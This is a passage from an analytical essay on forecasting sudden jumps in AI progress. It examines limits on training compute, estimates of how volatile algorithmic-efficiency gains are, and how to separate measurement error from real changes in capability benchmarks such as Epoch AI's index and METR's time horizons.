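| On trend | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | $2.9 billion |
| Three extra years | 2 × 10²⁹ | $260 billion |
| Five extra years | 4 × 10³⁰ | $5.3 trillion |

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, and world investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. A three-year jump would cost five times OpenAI's budget, and a five-year jump would cost about five times the world's annual investment. Training budgets also grow more slowly than compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, budgets would take more than five years to grow 91-fold. Companies may not be able to borrow much more either, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that investment by five of the largest technology companies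 would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Larger jumps were possible when training runs were small. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, the ten-thousandfold increase in spending that one of Sempere's commenters imagined after GPT-3 would equal six years of progress.

### If one developer used all its chips at once

The strongest reason to expect a large jump anyway is that the chips for one may already exist. Developers divide their compute between serving customers, running experiments and training many models, and any developer could put all of its compute into a single run. A nine-month run started in January 2026 would have ended in October, when the trend from Grok 4 had reached 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

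| Chips devoted to the run | H100 equivalents | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single data centre | 0.47 million | 0.2 |
| All of OpenAI's | 1.7 million | 1.1 |
| All of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's | at most 4 million | 1.6 |
| All AI chips in operation worldwide | 16 million | 2.6 |

The figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI's list of sites, and the others come from its estimates of who uses the world's chips. A company that gave up its revenue and its other research for nine months would have gained about one year. Even all the world's chips would not have been enough to gain three years, at least with 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic would add about half a year to each row, because it roughly doubles an H100's speed and Epoch AI counts operations equally whatever their precision.

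The concentrated run looks like a bigger jump if the undisclosed runs of 2026 were no larger than Grok 4. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026, to nearly 7 million H100 equivalents. Using all of that capacity for nine months in 2027 would put OpenAI 2.2 years ahead of where one year of normal growth from Grok 4 would have put it. But OpenAI would have to coordinate a single run across many sites, since the largest known data centre holds the equivalent of only 1.5 million H100s.

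New chips will not restore the headroom. Juniewicz and You estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, they will use up about five months of headroom every year. Sales can surge, and Epoch AI estimates that they grew roughly sixfold in 2023. But a repeat would supply only 2.4 times as many new chips as the current trend, which is worth seven months of growth in training compute. Power takes even longer to add, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Within one year, a developer depends on sites that already exist or are under construction. Over three years, it could build more, although outsiders would see much of the construction in satellite images and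 permits.

These limits make the choice of tail less important for compute than for other measures. With *c* = 0.93, the chance of a two-year jump within one year is 1.6 percent under the Gaussian and 1.7 percent under the Student t. For a five-year jump, the Gaussian gives odds of 1 in 23 million and the Student t gives 1 in 750, which is far too high because the world does not have enough chips for such a run. Even a three-year jump, which has odds of 1 in 175 under the Student t, would require using most of the world's AI chips to train one model. A forecaster should therefore cut off the tail for actual training compute somewhere between two and three years, and treat a larger jump in the published series as a late disclosure or a revised estimate until there is evidence that the developer had enough chips.

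## Noise in estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Money and chips limit how far training compute can jump. A better training method needs little of either, so a large jump in algorithmic efficiency is easier to imagine. Such a jump is also much harder to measure, because researchers have to infer efficiency from the compute, data, date and performance of many models. Most of their methods assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate.

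### Retraining old models

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and count the compute that successive models need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet, the winning network of 2012, and then trained later designs until each matched its accuracy. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

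If each design is dated by the year of its paper, the efficiency record rose from 1 in 2012 to 4.3 in 2014, 21 in 2017, 25 in 2018 and 44 in 2019. The seven yearly gains, in powers of ten, were 0, 0.63, 0, 0, 0.69, 0.08 and 0.25. Their average is 0.23 and their standard deviation is 0.30, so the volatility ratio *c* is about 1.3. The gains are regular only over several years, although Hernandez and Brown write that most researchers found them surprisingly regular. In 2017 alone, the record gained 2.9 years' worth of progress at the average rate, which put it 1.9 years ahead of the trend for that year.

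With only seven changes, the 95 percent interval for *c* runs from about 0.8 to 2.9, even if the shocks are Gaussian. Small choices in training also affect the measurements. For every model except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule by which a network's adjustments shrink during training, which often made a model look two to four times more efficient. Removing a factor of two from the first change leaves *c* at 1.3, and removing a factor of four raises it to 1.7.

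The result also depends on the chosen level of performance. Batch normalisation barely raised the accuracy record when it appeared in 2015, but it cut the compute needed to match the Inception network's accuracy by a factor of 14. That equals about five years of progress at the rate measured for AlexNet-level accuracy, yet the record for the least compute needed to reach that accuracy did not improve that year.

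### Fitting a model to published results

Retraining is expensive, so later studies used the results that researchers had already published. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected 124 ImageNet models and estimated the compute behind each. In their model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for "effective compute" *C* and one for "effective data" *D*, plus random noise. The compute part is

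*C* = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

and *D* has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. A model that comes a year later gets 0.159 added to *C*, which is what it would get from 2.8 times more compute. Efficiency therefore doubles in ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the model to resampled versions of the dataset and got an average doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

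Erdil and Besiroglu estimate faster progress than Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. The estimates differ partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target that early models could reach with a little more compute. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fit, the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, but the compute needed for 88 percent halves every three weeks.

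Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Their starting point was a known scaling law in which loss falls as the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* grow. To this they added efficiency that improves with the year *t*:

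loss = *A* / (*N*e^(*gt*))^α + *B* / (*D*e^(*ht*))^β

Here *g* and *h* are the rates at which methods make better use of parameters and data. Because compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, effective compute grows at rate *g* + *h* and doubles every ln 2/(*g* + *h*) years. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

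Neither formula has a term for an unusually good or bad year. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate efficiency level for each year, but they had too few models for that, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. Ho and colleagues say their model gives no reliable information about short periods. They tested each year from 2016 to 2020 as the possible start of a single lasting change in speed. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller ones.

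Erdil and Besiroglu's noise term measures how much individual models differ from the trend, so it is not a volatility either. For a model like AlexNet, its standard deviation is equivalent to about a year of algorithmic progress. If some teams always had better methods than others, this scatter would be large even if the best methods improved at a constant rate.

### What a wide interval does not say

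The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time describes uncertainty about the average speed of progress, so its width doesn't show that progress was uneven. Estimating the probability of a jump requires the size of the yearly shocks around that average. If efficiency tripled every year but researchers had only a few badly documented models to judge by, the interval would be wide even though volatility was zero. Volatility could also be large when researchers know the average growth over the period exactly, as they would if progress came in rare leaps and the records were perfect.

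Someone who mistook the interval for a measure of volatility would convert it to doublings per year, divide its width by 3.92 to get a standard deviation, and divide that by the drift to get *c*.

| Estimate | 95% interval | *c* if misread as volatility | Resulting Gaussian chance of a three-year jump in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Doubling in 3.55–25.40 months | 0.55 | 1 in 34 million |
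| Ho and colleagues, as published | Doubling in 4.5–14.3 months | 0.33 | 1 in 50 billion billion |
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | Gains of 1.5–64× a year | 0.87 | 1 in 3,500 |

The last two rows describe the same eleven years of progress. The wider interval comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which recalculated it with updated data and kept the central estimate of threefold growth a year. This raised the calculated chance of a jump by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, although progress had not become less steady. With enough data, the interval and the calculated chance would both shrink towards zero, however irregular progress was.

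The misreading also leads to errors in longer forecasts. If the true doubling time is 4.5 months and a forecaster assumes 8.4, efficiency will pull ahead of the forecast each year by almost 0.9 years of progress at the assumed rate. This error in the assumed trend would look like a series of large shocks.

The volatility also can't be inferred from the interval published by Ho and colleagues, because much of that interval has other causes, such as inconsistent tests and the difficulty of separating better methods from growing compute, which rose together. If the interval came entirely from a random walk, where the standard error of the drift is *K* divided by the square root of the number of years, it would imply a *c* of about 1.1. The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, correcting this assumption could make the estimated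 growth up to nine times slower.

### The transformer and compute-optimal scaling

Individual innovations are better evidence about shocks. The largest is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Ho and colleagues added a term for it to their formula and estimated that it was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At their doubling time, that is two years of progress, with a range of 1.2 to 3.9 years. Hernandez and Brown report that a transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute.

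Compute-optimal scaling, often called Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 DeepMind model, is a smaller case. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four, equivalent to 8 to 17 months of algorithmic progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the total efficiency gain by testing innovations individually. They replaced newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and found that most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design, gives a total of 21.7-fold, but all the changes together produced only 7.9-fold, so combining gains measured one at a time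 overstates progress.

The researchers next trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. At the scale of 2023, the change from LSTMs to early transformers is worth 352-fold. Compute-optimal scaling multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they could account for multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain in efficiency is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the change to transformers provides 72 percent of the total, and compute-optimal scaling, whose benefit also depends on scale, brings that to 88 percent. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the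 total may be just 20-fold.

These large figures are extrapolated from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ operations, a factor of 100,000 below the 2023 scale, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the result. Developers had also spent years learning to scale transformers well, while few had tried to do the same with LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

We can still roughly calculate volatility from the innovations if we assume that the transformer's gain came in 2017, that the gain from compute-optimal scaling came in 2022, and that all other progress was spread evenly from 2012 to 2023. The table is based on these assumptions. In the rows based on Ho and colleagues, compute-optimal scaling counts as a threefold gain.

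| Transformer's gain | Based on | Jump from the transformer (years) | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2-fold in one year | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 45.7-fold in one year | Ho and colleagues, upper end | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 77-fold over three years | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 in each year | 1.0 |
| 77-fold in one year | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 352-fold in one year | Gundlach and colleagues | 7.1 | 2.4 |

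Whether the record already contains a three-year jump depends on which measurement of the transformer's gain is used and how quickly developers adopted it. The last row is too high, because nobody in 2017 had enough compute to get a 352-fold gain. The rows for 77-fold may also be somewhat high, since that figure is for a transformer with later refinements. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues falls short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total by a factor of 6.5. If the missing part came gradually, for example from better data, the *c* of 1.8 drops to 1.5.

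### What scale and concentration mean for the tail

When one innovation in eleven years supplies most of the progress, rare leaps or a heavy tail describe the shocks better than a Gaussian does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar pattern inside AI companies, which he says frequently find improvements worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Josephson and his team measured a combined gain of 3.5-fold from three refinements that work at any scale, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer in large models. The transformer and its derivatives made up nearly all the advances they found that need large amounts of compute.

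A single event is very weak evidence of how often such events happen. One leap in eleven years, the transformer, is compatible with any yearly rate from 0.2 to 51 percent. The true rate is probably in the lower part of that range, because the transformer is a large part of why researchers study the history of language models at all.

Scale dependence can make an innovation arrive less abruptly. A method that helps mainly in large models brings part of its gain when researchers publish it and the rest as training runs grow. Scale dependence also ties efficiency to compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as training runs get bigger, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year without any new ideas, while its advantage over a simpler transformer stays at twofold. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, as they assume, the advantage over the LSTM rises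 roughly with the cube root of compute. A three-year jump in compute, to 91 times the expected amount, would then raise efficiency measured against the LSTM almost fivefold, or by two years of progress, but would not change efficiency measured against the simpler transformer. A forecaster who counts a jump in compute and a jump in efficiency in full may therefore be counting part of the same event twice.

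### Newer estimates and the length of a year

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 are higher than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* derives one from the scale of ability that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Within a family of models that share a training method, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope, *k*, measures how much ability increases with compute, and the researchers attribute the rest of a model's ability to better methods. They find that better methods add 0.297 units of ability a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, that equals a yearly efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The LLaMA 2 slope gives fourfold and the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives twentyfold. The researchers do not know why the LLaMA 3.1 slope is so different.

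Most of this uncertainty has little effect on the volatility ratio. A wrong value of *k* multiplies every year's gain by about the same factor, so *K* and the drift change together and the changes mostly cancel. They don't cancel completely, because *k* also determines how much of each model's ability is attributed to compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the yearly fall in the compute other developers need to reach an existing level of ability. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The median fall across ability levels is 16-fold, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train small models on the output of larger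 ones.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the growth rates for single ability levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The spread doesn't measure yearly shocks either, because several of the trend lines cover only a few weeks or months. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute, which works out to a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

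Reasoning models are the most recent candidate for a large single innovation. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the gain was around 10-fold, with a range of 1 to 100. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which accounted for about half of the gain in Anthropic's models. On roughly a tenth of the benchmarks, reasoning made almost no difference.

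How many years a tenfold gain is worth depends on the drift.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Three extra years | A tenfold innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 20× | 2.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, judged by many benchmarks | 6× | 216× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 1,000× | 1 year |
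| MIRI | Catching up, including post-training | 16–60× | 4,100–216,000× | 0.6–0.8 years |

As with training compute, uncertainty about the drift makes the size of the jump uncertain. Under Epoch AI's 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold a year, a jump equal to three years of progress could be anything from an 8-fold to a 125,000-fold gain. A forecaster must also take the drift and the innovations from the same kind of estimate. Dividing the gain from reasoning, a post-training method, by a drift that covers only pre-training makes the jump look about twice as large.

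Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a gain of about threefold a year, but bases this on the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with Epoch AI's and with Amodei's guess of fourfold. Together, the three imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. However, one of the estimates concerns training and another concerns running models, so their agreement is weak support for either.

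Better data may explain much of the growth that researchers credit to algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs are fairly similar. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in open models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with changes in their training text, and attributes more of the improvement to the text. If that improvement comes from steady work on filtering and collecting text, efficiency is less volatile than the history of model designs suggests.

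### A range for the volatility ratio

The published fits cannot be used to estimate volatility because they assume a constant rate. The retrained ImageNet models give a *c* of 1.3, and the language-model reconstructions give 0.7 to 1.8, excluding the impossible 352-fold case. A working range of 0.7 to 1.8 is therefore reasonable, although it is based on a few innovations and almost entirely on data from before 2024. This range is higher than the 0.5 to 1 range for fast-improving technologies.

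| *c* | Three-year jump in one year, Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 1.3 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 71 |
| 1.8 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 32 |

Above a *c* of about 1.3, the choice between these two tails hardly matters, because a three-year jump is no longer far out in either. The symmetry of both curves is a bigger problem. With a *c* of 1.3, Gaussian noise would make efficiency fall in 22 percent of years, but it should rarely fall, because developers rarely forget methods that work. It is more realistic to expect small gains in most years and an occasional large one.

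## Separating measurement error from real changes in benchmark series

Benchmarks come closer than compute or efficiency to what most planners care about, but every score contains some error. A model whose score is two points too high looks the same as one that is really two points better. Forecasters who treat all the scatter in a benchmark series as real will therefore overestimate both the volatility of progress and the chance of a jump. To correct for this, they need to know how each benchmark works and how large its errors are.

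### How Epoch AI computes its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The method gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, then finds the values that best explain the results. In the index, the students are AI models and each benchmark counts as one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

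expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, measured by its index score, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α measures how quickly the expected score rises as models improve. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. At the recent rate of 14.2 points a year, models would need 11 months to make that gain on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

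Epoch AI estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using release dates, so the method does not force the trend to be straight. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent contain little information about ability. The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

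Epoch AI calculated the error bars in its September 2026 table by bootstrapping. It drew a new dataset at random from the observed scores, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the index again. It did this 500 times, and the middle 90 percent of a model's results formed its interval. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a probability distribution for each model's ability directly. The two anchor models have no error by definition, so each other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

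Bootstrapping shows how much a score depends on which results happened to be available, but it can't detect errors that affect most results in the same way. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores or optimise their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI reduces the first problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards.

### How METR computes a time horizon

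METR's time horizon uses almost the same formula, except that METR measures the difficulty of each task directly, as the time a human expert needs. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

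Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. With β = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

METR also bootstraps its error bars, and they are wide. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, it estimates at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

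Most of this error comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the same tasks does little to reduce it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. If a model succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its success rate on 14 such tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points, however many times it attempts each one.

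Errors in the estimated horizon grow near the top of the task set. The horizon is the task length at which the success curve falls to 50 percent, and for the best models that length is near or beyond the longest tasks, so only a few long tasks determine the estimate. If a bootstrap sample leaves out several that the model failed, the estimate rises sharply. If a model succeeded on every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon.

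How many months of progress an error represents depends on how fast time horizons grow. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), but more recent growth has been faster. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling, so a rise of 14.2 points a year implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The interval for Mythos Preview covers 2.7 doublings, which is about 11 months of progress at that rate and 19 months at the seven-month rate.

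The curve fit can also lower a model's measured horizon when its results improve. According to Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed reduces its horizon by about 25 percent, which would look like a loss of almost two months of progress. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and reaches 50 percent success at a shorter task length. METR's published figures have also changed because of a more ordinary problem, a mistake in its fitting method that it corrected in March 2026.

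### Steady progress on a curved scale

Even a perfectly accurate score can misrepresent the pace of progress. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰. In the table, the odds of getting a single step right double every year, from 1:1 to 128:1.

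| Year | Accuracy per step | Whole task correct | Gain over the year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 67% | 1.7% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 10.7% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 89% | 30.8% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 94% | 54.5% | 23.7 |
| 5 | 97% | 73.5% | 19.0 |
| 6 | 98.5% | 85.6% | 12.1 |
| 7 | 99.2% | 92.5% | 6.9 |

Although the model progressed at the same pace in both years, a forecaster who looked only at the pass rate would see almost no gain in the first year and a breakthrough in the second. At the pass rate's first-year pace, the second year's gain would have taken 5.5 years, so it counts as a jump of 4.5 years.

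The same curve can hide a real jump near the top. A year later, the pass rate of the model in the last row would be 96.2 percent with ordinary progress and 99.5 percent with a three-year jump. On a test with 100 such tasks, the difference is about three tasks, while chance alone shifts the result by about two.

Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in benchmark scores even without an all-or-nothing scoring rule. By Epoch AI's formula, models that start 28 points below ARC-AGI's difficulty and gain 14 points a year would score 0.3, 5, 50, 95 and 99.7 percent in successive years. Volatility calculated from these percentages would depend mostly on where the models were on this S-shaped curve. Forecasters should therefore first convert the scores to a scale on which steady progress is a straight line, as they do when they take the logarithm of a cost.

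### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over this effect when some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, including arithmetic problems on which small models did no better than chance. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

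A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When the researchers instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

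Wei replied that people often need exact answers. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for an answer with most of the digits right. In 2024, Du and colleagues found sharp changes even when they used continuous scores. Performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. That year, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that multiple-choice results are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option.

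Some of these changes are nevertheless predictable. Snell and colleagues, also in 2024, trained small models specifically on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a lower level of general capability. By measuring how this point moved with the amount of training data, they could sometimes predict when ordinary models would gain the ability, using models trained with as little as about a quarter of the compute.

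A smooth measure is better for estimating how unevenly the underlying technology advances, because a strict one adds jumps of its own. But an attack on a computer network may work only if the attacker gets all ten steps right. The network's defender needs to know when the pass rate will rise, and for them the jump from 2 to 31 percent in two years is real. They could still anticipate it by tracking the accuracy of single steps.

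### Whether ability scales have meaningful intervals

A curved score can be straightened by changing its scale, but Lewis argues that no scale is the right one. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in ability. If one student gets six questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that they are 50 percent better.

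Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this equivalence follows from the assumed formula. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50 to 73 percent, and a different curve would space the models differently. The data hardly help choose between curves. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in scores, and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent explained 86.8 percent.

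The ten-step task shows how the formula can mislead. A logistic curve converts the pass rates in the table into yearly gains of 2.9, 1.9, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 units of ability. Progress seems to slow down sharply, although the odds of getting each step right doubled every year. The raw pass rates are misleading too, because they make early progress look like an acceleration. Averaging over many benchmarks should reduce such distortions, but only if they don't all go in the same direction.

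The size of a jump in time horizon also depends on the scale used. On METR's updated task set, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which would make the logarithm of the horizon closer to ability. On that scale, the step is 1.3 doublings. On Epoch AI's index, it is 5.0 points, or about four months of progress in ten weeks.

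The same uncertainty applies to the faster trend since 2024. Lewis points out that it began around when benchmark designers started publishing many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep on Epoch AI's scale as earlier ones. METR's task set also changes around this point, from very short tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. Part of the acceleration in both measures could therefore come from the tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks may really be steeper and the index may correctly account for that.

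A commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with it. The objection matters less for estimating ordinary noise than for estimating a large jump. Stretching part of a scale changes the size of a deviation and the local rate of progress by about the same factor, so a model one month ahead of the trend stays about one month ahead. But a three-year jump would put the index more than 40 points above its trend line, far beyond the best current models, where no benchmark results yet show how much progress a point represents.

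One measure, how long the best model stays in the lead, depends only on the order of the models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. After a jump equal to three years of progress, the new leader would stay ahead for about three years if rivals kept improving at the old rate. But they would probably copy its methods and catch up sooner, so a short lead does not prove that the jump was small.

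### Removing measurement error

When measurement error is independent of real fluctuations, the variances add up:

observed variance = real variance + error variance

So a forecaster can estimate the real variance by subtraction. The steps are these:

1. Turn each error bar into a standard error. For Gaussian errors, a 90 percent interval is 3.29 standard errors wide and a 95 percent interval is 3.92.
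2. Square the standard errors and average them. This is the error variance of a typical score.
3. Subtract it from the variance of the residuals around the trend line. For changes from one score to the next, subtract it twice, because each change contains the errors of two scores.
4. If the result is negative, set it to zero. The series then contains no detectable real noise, though it may still contain some.
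5. Check whether unusually large and unusually small changes alternate.

The correlation between successive changes can help separate measurement error from real changes, because an error in one score affects two changes in opposite directions. Suppose a model's true scores are 0, 10, 20 and 30, but the second is measured two points too high. The measured changes are then 12, 8 and 10 instead of 10 each. If all the noise is independent measurement error with equal variance, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. If it consists of independent permanent shocks, as in a random walk, the correlation is zero.

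Epoch AI's index is a better choice for this calculation than the time horizon. The time-horizon interval for Opus 4.5 implies a standard error of 0.9 doublings, or almost four months of progress at the faster rate, while a typical error on the index is a little over one month.

### The 13 records on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The residuals in the table are relative to Epoch AI's own trend line. The last column shows each model's gain over the previous record minus the gain it would have made at the average rate.

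| Model | Released | Score | Trend line | Residual | Standard error | Gain beyond the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.66 | 1.5 | |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 141.03 | +1.64 | 0.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 145.06 | −0.43 | 1.4 | −2.3 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.69 | +1.37 | 1.0 | +1.8 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 147.82 | −0.31 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
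| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 | 0 (anchor) | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 | 1.1 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 154.07 | −1.01 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 154.96 | +0.11 | 1.3 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 157.14 | −0.92 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 158.23 | +0.32 | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
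| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 | 2.0 | −1.1 |

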